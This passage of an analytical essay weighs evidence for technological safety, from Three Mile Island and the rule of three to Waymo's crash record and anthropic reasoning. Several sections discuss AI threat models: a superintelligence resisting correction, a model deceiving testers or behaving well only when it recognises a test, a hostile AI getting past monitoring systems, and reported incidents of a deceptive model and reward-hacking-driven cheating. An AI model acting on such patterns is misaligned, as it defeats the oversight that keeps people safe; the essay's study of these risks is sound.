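The accident at Three Mile Island began when pumps in part of the plant's cooling system stopped. Emergency pumps started, but maintenance workers had left their valves closed two days earlier, and a repair tag hid one of the two lights that might have revealed this. A relief valve then opened to reduce the pressure in the reactor and stuck. The control panel indicated that it had closed, because the light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The valve stayed open for 140 minutes and let out a third of the reactor's cooling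 water, according to Ohio University's *Book Review Normal Accidents*. The operators followed their training, which made matters worse, and more than half the core melted. Perrow says in *Accidents, Normal* that the operators could easily have handled any one of the four failures by itself.

Perrow thinks two features make a system prone to such accidents. The first is interactive complexity, which means separate failures can combine in ways that nobody foresaw and that operators can't understand in time. The second is tight coupling, which means trouble in one part spreads quickly to others, with little slack to stop it. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since somebody else can take the class if a lecturer falls ill. A dam is tightly coupled but simple. A nuclear plant has both features. Extra safety devices don't always help, because each is another thing that can fail. At Three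 Mile Island, a newly installed safety device was one of the four things that failed.

Perrow uses "normal" to mean that the accidents are built into the system, even if they are rare. He writes, "It is normal for us to die, but we only do it once."

Perrow put aircraft in the same corner of his chart as nuclear plants. In *Charles Perrow's Normal Accidents*, Collins quotes one of Perrow's cases, in which wires rubbed together behind an airliner's coffee maker and started a fire in the cabin. A circuit breaker that should have cut the power failed to open, and no warning lights came on. The crew landed at night, overweight and without flaps or reverse thrust. The brakes caught fire and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway, but the passengers got out. Perrow put the airways, meaning the routes and their traffic control system, near the middle of the chart. Fixed lanes and separation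 rules keep aircraft apart, so a problem on one is less likely to affect another.

He then sorted technologies by how much harm their accidents could do and how costly it would be to use something else:

| Perrow's advice | When it applies | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Abandon | Great potential for catastrophe, cheap alternatives | Nuclear power, nuclear weapons |
| Restrict | Somewhat less potential for catastrophe, or costlier alternatives | Some marine transport, DNA research |
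| Tolerate and improve | Low risk, costly alternatives, or both | Air traffic control, chemical plants, mining |

Perrow thought that aircraft and reactors have accidents for similar reasons, but he wanted to improve air travel and abandon nuclear power. He counted a technology's usefulness only as what people would lose by doing without it. A reactor's electricity therefore counts for little if another kind of plant could supply it almost as cheaply.

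Perrow was writing about accidents, so his verdict on nuclear power excludes the harm that fossil fuels do in ordinary use. But if a country closes its reactors and burns more coal, deaths from the smoke are part of the harm done by the alternative. Counting them could move nuclear power out of the top row.

The theory also explains fewer disasters than one might expect. Perrow himself attributed the accidents at Bhopal and Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger to large, avoidable mistakes. He later observed that nearly all systems that began as complex and tightly coupled had become less so, and accepted that nuclear plants might become highly reliable. High reliability theorists think that training and a commitment to safety can prevent most accidents even in complex, tightly coupled systems.

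Perrow also called an accident catastrophic if it killed hundreds of people at once, but many people survive such accidents and can learn from them. His theory supports the fourth camp in a more limited way. If nobody can rule out failure in a complex, tightly coupled system, then safety depends on limiting the damage, which is impossible when the failure would be total.

### One try at superintelligence

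Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, believe that superintelligent AI would be such a system. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that it would kill everyone if companies built it with anything like today's methods. They think the problem is solvable. Adler explains in his review of the book that they expect people could solve it by trial and error, as the pioneers of flight did, if people could survive the errors. Yudkowsky and Soares would even like humanity to build superintelligence eventually.

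They also do not reject trade-offs in general. *We Know What It Looks Like When a Problem Is Being Treated with Respect*, on the book's website, praises the thoroughness of air crash investigations but concedes in a footnote that flying may now be too safe. Looser rules on pilot training and spare fuel could make tickets cheaper and save lives overall, because more people would fly instead of driving.

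Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, gives the Viking 1 lander, which NASA sent to Mars in the 1970s, as one example of having only one try. Engineers could correct its software by radio, but a 1982 update meant to protect its battery accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The lander could no longer receive corrections, and NASA never regained contact. An AI that resisted correction would likewise disable the means of repairing it.

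His view allows for some mistakes being survivable and for people learning some things beforehand. France could lose a skirmish in 1940 and carry on, and it had learned a great deal from the First World War. It had built the Maginot Line, a chain of forts along much of its border. But its generals expected the Ardennes forest to delay an invader long enough for them to move troops there. The Germans got through faster, and France fell before it could use what it had learned.

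Yudkowsky's argument relies on four claims about AI:

- Companies will build AI that could defeat humanity if it tried.
- Their training methods will probably give it goals that conflict with human survival.
- If it does turn on people, they will be unable to stop it or recover.
- Experience with weaker AI will not teach developers enough to prevent this.

The second claim matters because having only one try doesn't by itself make failure likely. A commenter on *Irretrievability* points out that Germany also had only one try in 1940, and it succeeded. In an interview with Clearer Thinking, Soares compares training with evolution to explain why AI developers would probably fail. Humans evolved a taste for sweet and fatty food because it led their ancestors to eat well, but they later invented Oreos, which satisfy that taste without nourishing them well. Similarly, an AI whose goals make it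 helpful today may do something quite different once it has more options. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, replies that evolution had no engineer watching over it who could pause it, run tests and make changes.

Kraus also doubts the third claim, because intelligence is not the same as power. A hostile AI might have to get past other AI systems that read its messages, and past laboratories that guard dangerous materials. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the other systems might side with it, since nobody would know how to control them either.

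### How much weaker AI can teach

The fourth claim is most directly about trial and error. Yudkowsky thinks a test is misleading if it is safe only because the AI is too weak to do harm. You can't find out whether someone would steal a billion dollars by lending him ten dollars, because he can work out which sum is worth stealing. Tests can also miss failures when no one is trying to deceive the tester. NASA lost its Mars Observer probe in 1993, probably because fuel vapour leaked, built up during the 11-month flight and exploded. Engineers understood the physics, but no ground test had reproduced the conditions of such a long flight.

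Several AI researchers are more hopeful. Sam Marks, in a passage that readers of *Irretrievability* collected, suggests that AI systems may try to deceive people before they are good at it, which would give developers a chance to respond. Joe Carlsmith adds that developers might catch an AI's takeover attempt and learn from it. Yudkowsky's defenders reply that he never denied such learning was possible, and that the dispute is over whether it will be enough.

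Kraus thinks Yudkowsky and Soares never explain why there should be a clean break between AI weak enough to study and AI too powerful for humanity to survive. If each generation is only slightly more capable than the last, methods that worked on one may mostly work on the next. This is the best reply to them, but a small increase in ability could still be what lets an AI hide its intentions or prevent its developers from switching it off.

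The events of 2026 fit both views. OpenAI found that GPT-6.1 Astra was deceptive and cancelled its release, much as Marks would hope. But tests can catch only deception that testers can recognise, so this success is weak evidence that they would catch a model that deceives more skilfully.

### Safety that comes from taking risks

Aaron Wildavsky, an American political scientist, thought demanding safety in advance would make people less safe. He defended this view in a letter to *American Scientist* four days after the accident at Three Mile Island began. In *Trial Without Error*, Wildavsky (1979) objects to a rule of "no trials without guarantees against error". He argues that people learn by making mistakes and correcting them, so if they may try only what they already know to be safe, they can't try anything new. The steam engine would have failed such a test, he says, and its later, safer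 versions would never have existed.

He also argues that the possible evils are endless, and that a society that spends its money guarding against all of them has less left to deal with the one that does happen. He adds that bans can push people towards substitutes they know less about. Contemporary Thinkers gives his example of drugs and chemicals that are very slightly toxic but have a long record of use. He also complains that people who count future interests without any time limit give them infinite value, at the expense of everyone alive now.

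Wildavsky distinguished anticipation, the effort to prevent harm, from resilience, the ability to recover from it. He wanted some of each, but usually preferred resilience. Short (1990) reports in *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* that Wildavsky favoured anticipation only when people can both predict the danger and know what to do about it. By that standard he would probably leave an AI takeover to resilience, since experts agree on neither the danger nor what to do about it.

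But a society can't recover from its own extinction, and Wildavsky's theory allows for this more than his rule does. His "rule of sacrifice" is that the whole stays stable because its parts take risks and some of them fail. Airlines and steam engines can be such parts, because the rest of society survives when one fails. Taleb and his co-authors similarly welcome progress through mistakes that stay local. In *Searching for Safety*, Wildavsky agrees that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. In his letter he wrote that he would want to limit nuclear power if it were about to dominate the energy industry, because a country that relies on one source has nothing to fall back on.

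Wildavsky's argument is strong against a ban on medical chatbots or driverless taxis, whose mistakes are usually small enough to correct, but weak against a ban on AI that might escape all control. Even for smaller errors, Short objects, much as Hansson does, that Wildavsky pays little attention in his totals to who bears the harm.

### Deaths from delay

If a new medicine would save 10,000 people a year and it is held back two years for more tests, 20,000 people would die whom it could have saved. The psychologist Jonathan Baron sees the precautionary principle as a case of omission bias, the tendency to judge harm from acting more severely than equal harm from failing to act. Gelman (2015) mentions this objection on his statistics blog, although he agrees with Taleb that global risks need different treatment from individual ones.

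Taleb and his co-authors answer the objection that genetically modified crops might relieve hunger by comparing it to urging poor people to play Russian roulette for money. They also say there are safer ways to feed people. The United States was turning more than 40 per cent of its corn crop into ethanol, and by their figures that corn could have fed two thirds of a billion people. For vitamin A deficiency, which modified "golden rice" is meant to treat, they suggest adding vitamins to ordinary food.

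This is a good reply if governments adopt the alternatives. If they don't, caution leaves people hungry, and it is unfair to dismiss them as a distraction. The same is true of patients who die waiting for a cure that more advanced AI would have found. But a delay usually means losing some years of benefits, whereas extinction means losing all the later years too. That is a reason to accept some delay for a real reduction in the risk of extinction, though not an endless delay for a trivial reduction.

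Delay can itself be dangerous. During the Second World War, some scientists on the American atomic bomb project worried that an explosion might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone on Earth. One of them, Arthur Compton, decided that he would leave the project if the chance was higher than 3 in a million, even though Nazi Germany might then get the bomb first. He chose this limit by comparing the risk of extinction with another terrible outcome that humanity could survive. The scientists understood the physics well enough to calculate that the danger was remote, but AI developers have no comparable calculation.

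### Does talk of extinction hide the real dangers?

Some critics think the fourth camp is worrying about the wrong thing. A November 2026 essay in Breakthrough Journal argues that the AI safety debate spends too much time on extinction and too little on how people might use AI to cause disasters short of it. The essay calls for analysts to trace the pathways to catastrophe, and cites a 2025 RAND Corporation study that ruled out extinction by nuclear war because there are too few warheads. But the risk of a war that killed hundreds of millions of people would still be a reason to keep AI away from nuclear weapons.

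They are right that harms short of extinction also warrant concern. Tracing a pathway also shows where to block it, for example by securing a laboratory or a power grid, and these defences are useful whether the attacker is a person or an AI. But a list of pathways includes only those that someone has thought of. Nobody at Three Mile Island had predicted the combination of failures that melted the core, and a superintelligent opponent would presumably look for a route that wasn't on the list. Yet if Yudkowsky and Soares never have to describe a plausible route, no evidence about any particular route could count against their argument.

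The critics also think the recent incidents have ordinary explanations. The essay attributes the Hugging Face attack to impossible tasks, a poorly secured test environment, and training that rewarded cheating. *AI's risks are no reason for panic*, a Bloomberg editorial from October 2026 carried by The Korea Times, says that known security practices can reduce such risks and that experts have reached no consensus that extinction is likely. The lack of consensus is a reason to doubt confident predictions of doom, but it doesn't show that the chance of extinction is negligible. Ordinary causes aren't reassuring in themselves either, since an ordinary software mistake permanently ended contact with Viking 1.

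The essay compares tests of AI models to test flights, in which pilots push a prototype to extremes to find out how it fails. Test pilots usually fly over empty land or sea so that a crash will harm few people on the ground. The test that led to the Hugging Face attack failed to protect outsiders in this way.

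## How much safety a record of use can prove

A prototype that has made a hundred test flights without crashing almost certainly doesn't have a crash rate of one flight in ten. An aircraft with that rate would complete a hundred flights safely only about once in 38,000 attempts. But an aircraft that crashes once in a thousand flights would complete them safely 90 per cent of the time, and it would still be far too dangerous for airline use. A clean record is strong evidence against high failure rates but weak evidence against low ones, and a fairly simple calculation shows which rates a given record makes unlikely.

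### The rule of three

Let p be the chance of failure in one trial, which could be a flight, a mile of driving or an emergency that a safety system has to handle. If p is the same every time and the trials don't affect one another, the chance of getting through n trials without a failure is

(1 − p)^n

The larger p is, the less likely a clean record becomes. To find a ceiling for p at the usual 95 per cent standard, we look for the failure rate that would produce such a clean record only 5 per cent of the time:

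(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

After 1,000 flights without a crash, an engineer can claim with 95 per cent confidence that the crash rate is below 3 in 1,000. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The figure is an upper limit, so the true rate may be far lower. The confidence level means that if the rate were above this limit, a record this clean would turn up less than 5 per cent of the time. It does not mean that there is a 95 per cent chance that the rate is below the limit.

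After n uses without a failure, we can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n, and 99 per cent confident that it is below about 4.6/n. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, give the example of a safety system that handles 4,602 test emergencies without failing. Its owner can be 99 per cent confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 emergencies, provided that the tests resemble real use and the testers notice every failure. A record with one failure is still useful, but the 95 per cent limit rises to about 4.7/n.

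A stronger safety claim requires proportionally more testing. For the strictest level in IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, one table of suggested evidence lists 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years on one machine.

Evidence can support more modest claims. Sizewell B, a nuclear reactor in England, has software that should shut it down in an emergency. The original plan required the software to fail no more than once in 10,000 emergencies, but in the early 1990s the industry's experts couldn't agree that the evidence supported this. Bishop and colleagues report that a review of the whole plant found one failure in 1,000 emergencies would be acceptable, partly because the plant could rely more on a simpler backup without software. The regulators accepted that figure based on other evidence, and extensive tests later supported it.

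### What a clean stretch predicts

Most people want to know how likely the system is to keep working, and an upper limit on its failure rate doesn't directly answer that. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) answers it with Bayes' theorem.

Let λ be the number of failures per hour. If we knew λ, the chance of running for t hours without a failure would be e^(−λt). Littlewood and Strigini imagine an observer who knows nothing about the system and treats every value of λ as equally plausible. After t₀ hours without a failure, Bayes' theorem tells her to weight each value by e^(−λt₀), the chance that a system with that rate would have got this far. Scaled so that they add up to 1, the weights are t₀e^(−λt₀). To find the chance R(t) of another t hours without a failure, she averages e^(−λt) over these weights:

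R(t) = ∫ e^(−λt) × t₀e^(−λt₀) dλ = t₀ / (t + t₀)

where the integral runs over all values of λ from zero upwards. If t equals t₀, the answer is one half. This is where the even chance of running for as long again comes from, which Bloomfield and Rushby use in their argument for gradual deployment. After 1,000 clean hours, the formula gives:

| Further hours | Chance of no failure |
|---|---|
| 10 | 99% |
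| 100 | 91% |
| 1,000 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 9% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1% |

If its record of use is the only evidence, a technology must run for a billion hours without trouble to establish an even chance that it will run for another billion without trouble.

An observer who finds every failure rate equally plausible must take seriously a machine that fails a thousand times a second, and Littlewood and Strigini admit that this starting point is rather unrealistic. They therefore consider an engineer who already has some faith in the system. She needs an even chance that it will run for a million hours without failing, but she can test it for only 1,000. In their example, the test raises her confidence only from 46 per cent to the 50 per cent she needs.

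That example slightly understates what testing can show. With a different starting belief from the same mathematical family, 1,000 hours without failure would raise her confidence from 25 per cent to 50. But she must already believe there is a one in four chance that the system will run a thousand times longer than anyone has tested it, and she needs good reasons for that belief that don't come from the test.

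A small doubt can matter more than an impressive claim. If an expert is 99 per cent sure that a system fails less than once in 100,000 uses, Bishop and colleagues calculate that the chance of failure on the next use could still be slightly more than 1 in 100, because in the worst case the remaining 1 per cent is the chance that the system always fails. A record of use helps a great deal here, because a system that always fails will fail the first time it is used.

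### Why debugging slows down

When a system does fail in testing, engineers usually fix the fault and carry on, so its reliability should improve with use. Littlewood and Strigini followed this process in a command and control system. After each group of failures, they used a statistical model to estimate how long the system would now run, on average, before the next one. Some of their figures, in units of running time, are:

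| Failures so far | Total running time | Average time to next failure | Total divided by average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6,380 | 289 | 22 |
| 70 | 16,186 | 438 | 37 |
| 100 | 42,015 | 776 | 54 |
| 130 | 74,364 | 1,054 | 70 |

The system was becoming more reliable, but at a slowing rate. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total running time grew almost twelvefold, while the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

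Some faults cause errors far more often than others. Engineers find the frequent ones first, and removing them helps a lot. Many rare faults remain, and each takes a long time to find and makes little difference when removed. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running. A program with 5,000 such faults would still fail about once a year because of them, and fixing one would barely change that rate.

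A repair can also introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how bad that fault might be. Littlewood and Strigini cite evidence that some large systems eventually stop improving, because the next fix is as likely to do harm as good. So nobody can assume that the early rate of improvement will continue until failures are extremely rare. This doesn't refute the repair claim, since the system in the table became much more reliable.

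### A method that has always worked

Sometimes a developer cites the record of its earlier products rather than that of the product in question. A company may say that it built ten systems the same way, that all of them proved extremely reliable, and that the eleventh will too.

Let s be the chance that the method succeeds on any one project. If we begin by treating every value of s from 0 to 1 as equally plausible, then after n successes in n projects, the chance that the next project succeeds is

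(n + 1) / (n + 2)

Before its first project, the method has an even chance of success. After ten successes in a row, the chance is 11/12, which leaves about an 8 per cent chance of failure. It takes 98 successes in a row to reach a 99 per cent chance of success.

The 8 per cent isn't a forecast, because the company presumably knows more about its eleventh system than the formula assumes. But ten successes alone can't support much more confidence, and Littlewood and Strigini think the calculation is probably too optimistic. It assumes that the new project resembles the old ones, but engineers have no accepted way to measure how similar two programs are. It also assumes that the first ten were successes, which takes years of use to establish.

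Littlewood and Strigini expect a good development method and a long failure-free test to support a stronger claim together than either would alone, though not a dramatically stronger one. In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, they observe that cheap computing had made it possible to simulate far more testing than before. The main doubt then becomes whether the simulation is right and whether it would recognise a failure. They also complain that readers had credited them with a fixed limit, such as 1 failure in 10,000 uses, beyond which nobody can justify a claim. They had proposed no such limit, since the amount of evidence available varies from one system to another.

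### Fifty clean years

These difficulties are worst for rare disasters. Suppose that some technology could cause a disaster that everyone would notice and most people would survive, and that fifty years have passed without one. One expert thinks the risk is 0.1 per cent a year and another thinks it is 1 per cent. The chance of fifty clean years is

0.999^50 ≈ 95 per cent

if the first expert is right, and

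0.99^50 ≈ 61 per cent

if the second is. The record fits the first expert better, but only by a factor of 95/61, or about 1.6. Someone who used to think the two experts equally likely to be right should now favour the first by odds of 1.6 to 1. Someone who used to think the higher figure ten times as likely should still think it about six times as likely.

The difference between a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent and one of 1 per cent matters, because over a century the first means about a 10 per cent chance of disaster and the second about 63 per cent. Yet it would take about 330 years without a disaster to shift the odds by a factor of 20 towards the lower figure. By the rule of three, fifty years without a disaster show only that the yearly risk is below about 6 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence.

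More trials would settle the matter much sooner. If the technology consisted of 1,000 plants, each with its own yearly risk, we would expect about 50 accidents in fifty years if the first expert were right and about 500 if the second were. Aviation's record is so informative because airlines make tens of millions of separate flights a year. A technology that exposes everyone to the same single danger gets only one trial a year, however many people use it.

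### How many miles a driverless car needs

Cars come much closer to aircraft in this respect. In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, worked out for the RAND Corporation how far driverless cars would have to travel to prove themselves. Americans suffered 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of three, a fleet that wanted to show with 95 per cent confidence that it was at least as safe would need

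3 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about twelve and a half years.

If driverless cars had a death rate 20 per cent lower than that of human drivers, a fleet would need to drive about 11 billion miles to have a good chance of proving it. If the rate were only 5 per cent lower, the fleet would need 215 billion miles. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so testing the injury rate takes far less driving. A fleet that drove 3.9 million miles without an injury would show that it at least matched the human rate of reported injuries.

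Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot "drive their way to safety" before they put cars on sale. They recommended other kinds of testing, pilot programmes, and rules that regulators could revise as evidence came in. The safety record of human drivers, against which these cars are judged, also changes over time. The American death rate was 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994, and much of the fall since then came from better vehicles.

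### Waymo's record

Waymo reports that its taxis had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of June 2026. The company compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the five areas where it operates: Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It calculates that, over the same distance, its cars had 82 per cent fewer crashes that injured anyone, 95 per cent fewer that caused a serious injury or death, and 93 per cent fewer that injured pedestrians.

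The comparison is fairly careful. Waymo counts a crash if anyone was hurt, inside or outside its car, no matter who was at fault. The human figures come from police reports and mileage data for the same areas, and Waymo adjusts them because its taxis spend more time in some parts of a city than others. It also adjusts for the roughly one third of injury crashes that people never report. It doesn't do this for serious crashes, so if some of those go unreported too, the real gap is larger. Anyone can download the data and check the calculations.

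The 82 per cent figure is based on roughly 180 Waymo crashes, where human drivers would have had about 1,020, which is plenty of evidence. The 95 per cent figure is based on only about 3 crashes, compared with 58 for human drivers. With so few crashes, luck could account for some of the gap, but a true reduction much below 85 per cent would be hard to reconcile with the data. Waymo reported reductions of 92 per cent after about 170 million miles and 94 per cent after 220 million (Waymo, 2026), so the estimate has been steady, although each figure includes the earlier miles.

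Waymo's record does not yet show that its taxis have a lower rate of fatal crashes than human drivers. Its mileage is now close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but their figure assumes that nobody dies. In September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo taxi and fell into the road, where another car struck and killed the rider, as tucson.com's *Data* (2026) reports. The taxi may not have been at fault, but a comparison that counts crashes regardless of fault has to include this one. It was the only death in the crash reports from June 2025 to May 2026, which cover just part of Waymo's mileage. Even if it were the only fatal crash in all 271.3 million miles, the 95 per cent ceiling would be about 1.7 per 100 million miles, above the human rate of 1.09, and any other fatal crash would raise the ceiling further. The human rate also includes fast rural roads and motorways, which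 Waymo's comparison leaves out. The company says it hasn't yet driven far enough to compare fatal crashes.

An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that American insurers fund, supports the general picture. It examined about 50 million of Waymo's driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. From the crash reports, its researchers identified 64 crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives a crash rate 68 per cent below that of human drivers. The rate was 76 per cent lower in Phoenix but only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco, and in Austin, where Waymo had driven little, it was 4 per cent higher than that of human drivers. IIHS could not calculate a rate for any other company, because the others don't publish their mileage.

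Both comparisons use an average over all human drivers, including drunk drivers and people in old cars without modern safety equipment. A sober driver in a new car would be harder to beat. A study by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo suggests that the age of the cars matters little. In 25 million miles of driving, Waymo had 92 per cent fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90 per cent fewer than drivers of recent models. Waymo's figures also come from cities with almost no snow, and they don't adjust for the time of day.

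Within these limits, the record shows that Waymo's taxis injure far fewer people on city streets than the drivers they replace. Bloom's argument for driverless taxis needed this kind of data. But Waymo relies on a safety case, rather than this record, to decide whether a new version of its software is ready. It uses the crash figures afterwards to check whether its method is working.

### When the past stops being a guide

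All these calculations assume that the next trial will be like the earlier ones. In *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, Daniels and Tudor (2022) argue that software breaks this assumption so often that its statistical failure rates deserve little trust. Software doesn't wear out as metal does, and a program that fails in certain circumstances will fail every time they recur. Bishop and colleagues accept this but still defend using probability, because nobody knows in advance which circumstances cause failure or when they will arise.

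That is a good defence when the circumstances arise more or less at random, but sometimes they don't. Daniels and Tudor describe a program that can't handle 29 February. If it starts on 1 March 2016, it will run perfectly for 35,040 hours, then fail on 29 February 2020. Another program counts its runs and works correctly 65,535 times, then fails when the counter overflows.

**Changed versions.** Strictly speaking, a record applies only to the version that produced it. Waymo pools its miles across many versions of its software because splitting them up would leave too few crashes to compare. This seems reasonable if each version is a modest improvement on the last, just as the records of earlier airliners can count as evidence for a new one. But AI companies often replace a model within months, and the new one can do things that the old one couldn't. Correcting faults also affects how much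 a record shows. According to Daniels and Tudor, 10,000 hours with ten failures are much weaker evidence than 10,000 hours with none, even if all ten faults have been repaired and no known fault remains.

A technology's safety record may not hold when conditions change. The Ariane 5 rocket reused guidance software that had worked well on Ariane 4. The new rocket picked up sideways speed faster, a number grew too large for the software to handle, and the rocket destroyed itself less than a minute into its first flight in 1996. In a milder case, Waymo paused motorway trips in May 2026 because of problems around roadworks. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026) reports eleven later incidents in which Waymo's cars entered closed lanes, after which the company stopped motorway trips again. Nobody was hurt, but more than 200 million miles on city streets had not established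 how the cars would behave on motorways.

The length of each use matters too. Daniels and Tudor point out that a million copies of a program running for an hour each provide no evidence that any copy will last for two hours, even though their total running time is the same as that of one copy running for a million hours. Similarly, Microsoft's Bing chatbot made threats only in long conversations, so short ones would not have revealed the problem.

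A car that can't go faster than 30 miles per hour could drive a billion miles without testing whether its brakes work at 80. A weak model's years of good behaviour likewise don't test whether it would misuse skills it lacks, which is why Yudkowsky distrusts tests that are safe only because the AI is weak. Weaker models may still show early signs of trouble, but applying this evidence to a stronger model requires a theory of how behaviour changes with ability, which more hours of using the weaker model won't provide.

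**Different behaviour in tests.** In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had sold diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test. The cars ran their pollution controls fully during the test and cut them back on the road, where some emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. More laboratory tests of the same kind would have strengthened the false conclusion that the cars were clean. An AI model might learn during training to behave well when it recognises a test, without being programmed to. Records from real use are better evidence, but they would also miss a model that behaves badly only when it has an opportunity that hasn't yet come up.

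An honest model and a patient, deceptive one would both behave well today, so by Bayes' theorem neither one day of good behaviour nor a thousand shifts the odds between them. Developers need evidence that would differ between the two, such as the model's internal reasoning or its behaviour when it believes that nobody is watching.

### If nobody is left to keep the record

The fifty-year example was about a disaster that people could survive. If a disaster would kill everyone, anyone looking back is certain to find a clean record, as with technology B. Some philosophers and scientists conclude that our survival so far is no evidence that the risk was low. Others call the resulting bias an "anthropic shadow", because no one would be left to record an extinction.

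Milan Ćirković illustrates the bias with a simple model in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007). In an invented example of such a model, 100 planets each have a 50 per cent chance of a terrible asteroid impact. About 50 are hit, and intelligent life later exists on only 5 of those and on all 50 of the others. Astronomers on these 55 planets study their own planet's history, and those on only 5 planets, or 9 per cent, find an impact. If they take 9 per cent as the risk, they will underestimate it by a factor of more than five.

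Critics of the anthropic shadow accept this count but deny that the survivors must be misled. The astronomers' existence is also evidence, because they would be less likely to exist if impacts were common. If the chance of an impact is 50 per cent, 50 planets in 100 end up with both astronomers and a clean history. If it is 10 per cent, 90 do. A clean history then favours the lower risk by a factor of 90/50, or 1.8, just as it would if impacts killed nobody. The shadow arises only if an astronomer ignores the evidence of her own existence. She then considers only the share of surviving astronomers who have a clean history, which is 91 per cent at the higher risk and 99 per cent at the lower, and concludes that her own clean history shows almost nothing.

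The philosopher John Leslie's story of the firing squad supports the critics. Fifty marksmen fire at a prisoner and all of them miss. He would be dead if they had hit him, so he could only have observed them missing, but he should still suspect that they missed on purpose. Similarly, fifty years of survival would surely count against a prediction that a technology had a 50 per cent chance of ending the world each year, because if it were true, the chance of surviving that long would have been about 1 in a million billion.

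For small risks, the dispute makes little difference, because survival is weak evidence of safety at best. If the critics are right, fifty years of survival favour a yearly extinction risk of 0.1 per cent over one of 1 per cent by a factor of only 1.6. If they are wrong, the factor is 1, which means that survival favours neither estimate.

Other evidence can sometimes avoid this problem. When physicists built a particle collider at Brookhaven in New York, some people feared that it might destroy the Earth. One reply was that natural collisions in space had never done so. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom object in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* that observers can only exist in places that haven't been destroyed. They used the ages of planets instead. If such catastrophes were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before destruction became likely, yet the Earth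 formed rather late. From this they calculated that natural catastrophes of this kind strike a planet less than once in a billion years. We have no comparable data from other planets on the results of building advanced AI.

### What a billion users show

More than a billion people use AI, which is excellent evidence about some dangers. If a billion people used a chatbot for a day and none suffered a sudden, unmistakable injury from it, the rule of three would put the risk below 3 in a billion per person per day. Users also try far more things than any team of testers could think of. If an ordinary question could make a popular model immediately do something disastrous, someone would probably have asked it by now.

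The record is much weaker evidence about harm that also has other causes, like the extra lung cancers in Hansson's example. If chatbots raised the yearly rate of depression among a billion users from 5 per cent to 5.1, a million more people would be ill, but nobody could pick them out from the other 50 million. Researchers would have to compare users with similar people who don't use chatbots, as Waymo compares its taxis with human drivers on the same streets. But people who avoid chatbots may differ from users in many other ways.

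A billion users also provide only a few trials of the models themselves, because most of those users share a few models. If the worry is that a developer's methods might produce a model that turns against people, each model is one trial. After ten models without a disaster, the chance that the next one causes a disaster is about 1 in 12 if we know nothing else, whether each had a thousand users or a hundred million. Most use so far has also been in short exchanges, so it provides little evidence about the safety of agents that work for weeks with access to a company's computers.

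Better records would help. IIHS found that regulators couldn't properly monitor even driverless cars, because most companies report their crashes but not their miles. To let outsiders calculate a failure rate, AI companies would need to publish both the harm and the amount of use, separately for each model and each kind of work.

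## Whether accidents and near misses lead to repair or to complacency

A near miss is an event that could easily have been a disaster but, by luck, was not. Engineers can conclude from one that something is wrong with the machine, or that the machine is robust enough to withstand such events. Altman hopes AI companies will draw the first conclusion and learn enough from small accidents to prevent large ones. The aviation industry often does this. But some organisations have seen the same warning sign for years and grown more confident each time no disaster followed.

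Both conclusions have some basis, because

chance of disaster = chance of the fault × chance that the fault leads to disaster

After a near miss, engineers should usually raise their estimate of how likely the fault is to occur, since it has now occurred, and lower their estimate of how likely it is to cause serious harm, since it did little harm this time. The common mistake is to lower the second estimate much further than the evidence allows.

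### The Space Shuttle's O-rings

Each Space Shuttle took off with two solid-fuel boosters, which the contractor Morton Thiokol built in segments. A pair of rubber O-rings sealed each joint between segments to keep hot gas from leaking out. The design did not allow for any gas damage to the rings, but when engineers inspected the boosters from the second flight, in November 1981, they found that hot gas had eaten into one.

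The engineers took the damage to the shuttle booster's rubber sealing ring seriously. They judged it acceptable because test rings still sealed with even more rubber cut out of them, and because each joint had a second ring as a backup. When later boosters came back with more damage, they again found reasons to think that the joints would hold. In 1985 gas burned through the first ring of a joint in one booster's nozzle and damaged the backup too, but the shuttles kept flying.

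In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan used the term "normalization of deviance" for the process by which an organisation comes to treat repeated warning signs as normal because nothing terrible has yet followed. This can happen without anyone being reckless. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) explains that Vaughan was arguing against the idea that managers had knowingly gambled with lives to keep to a schedule. The managers followed NASA's procedures and sincerely believed that the shuttle was safe.

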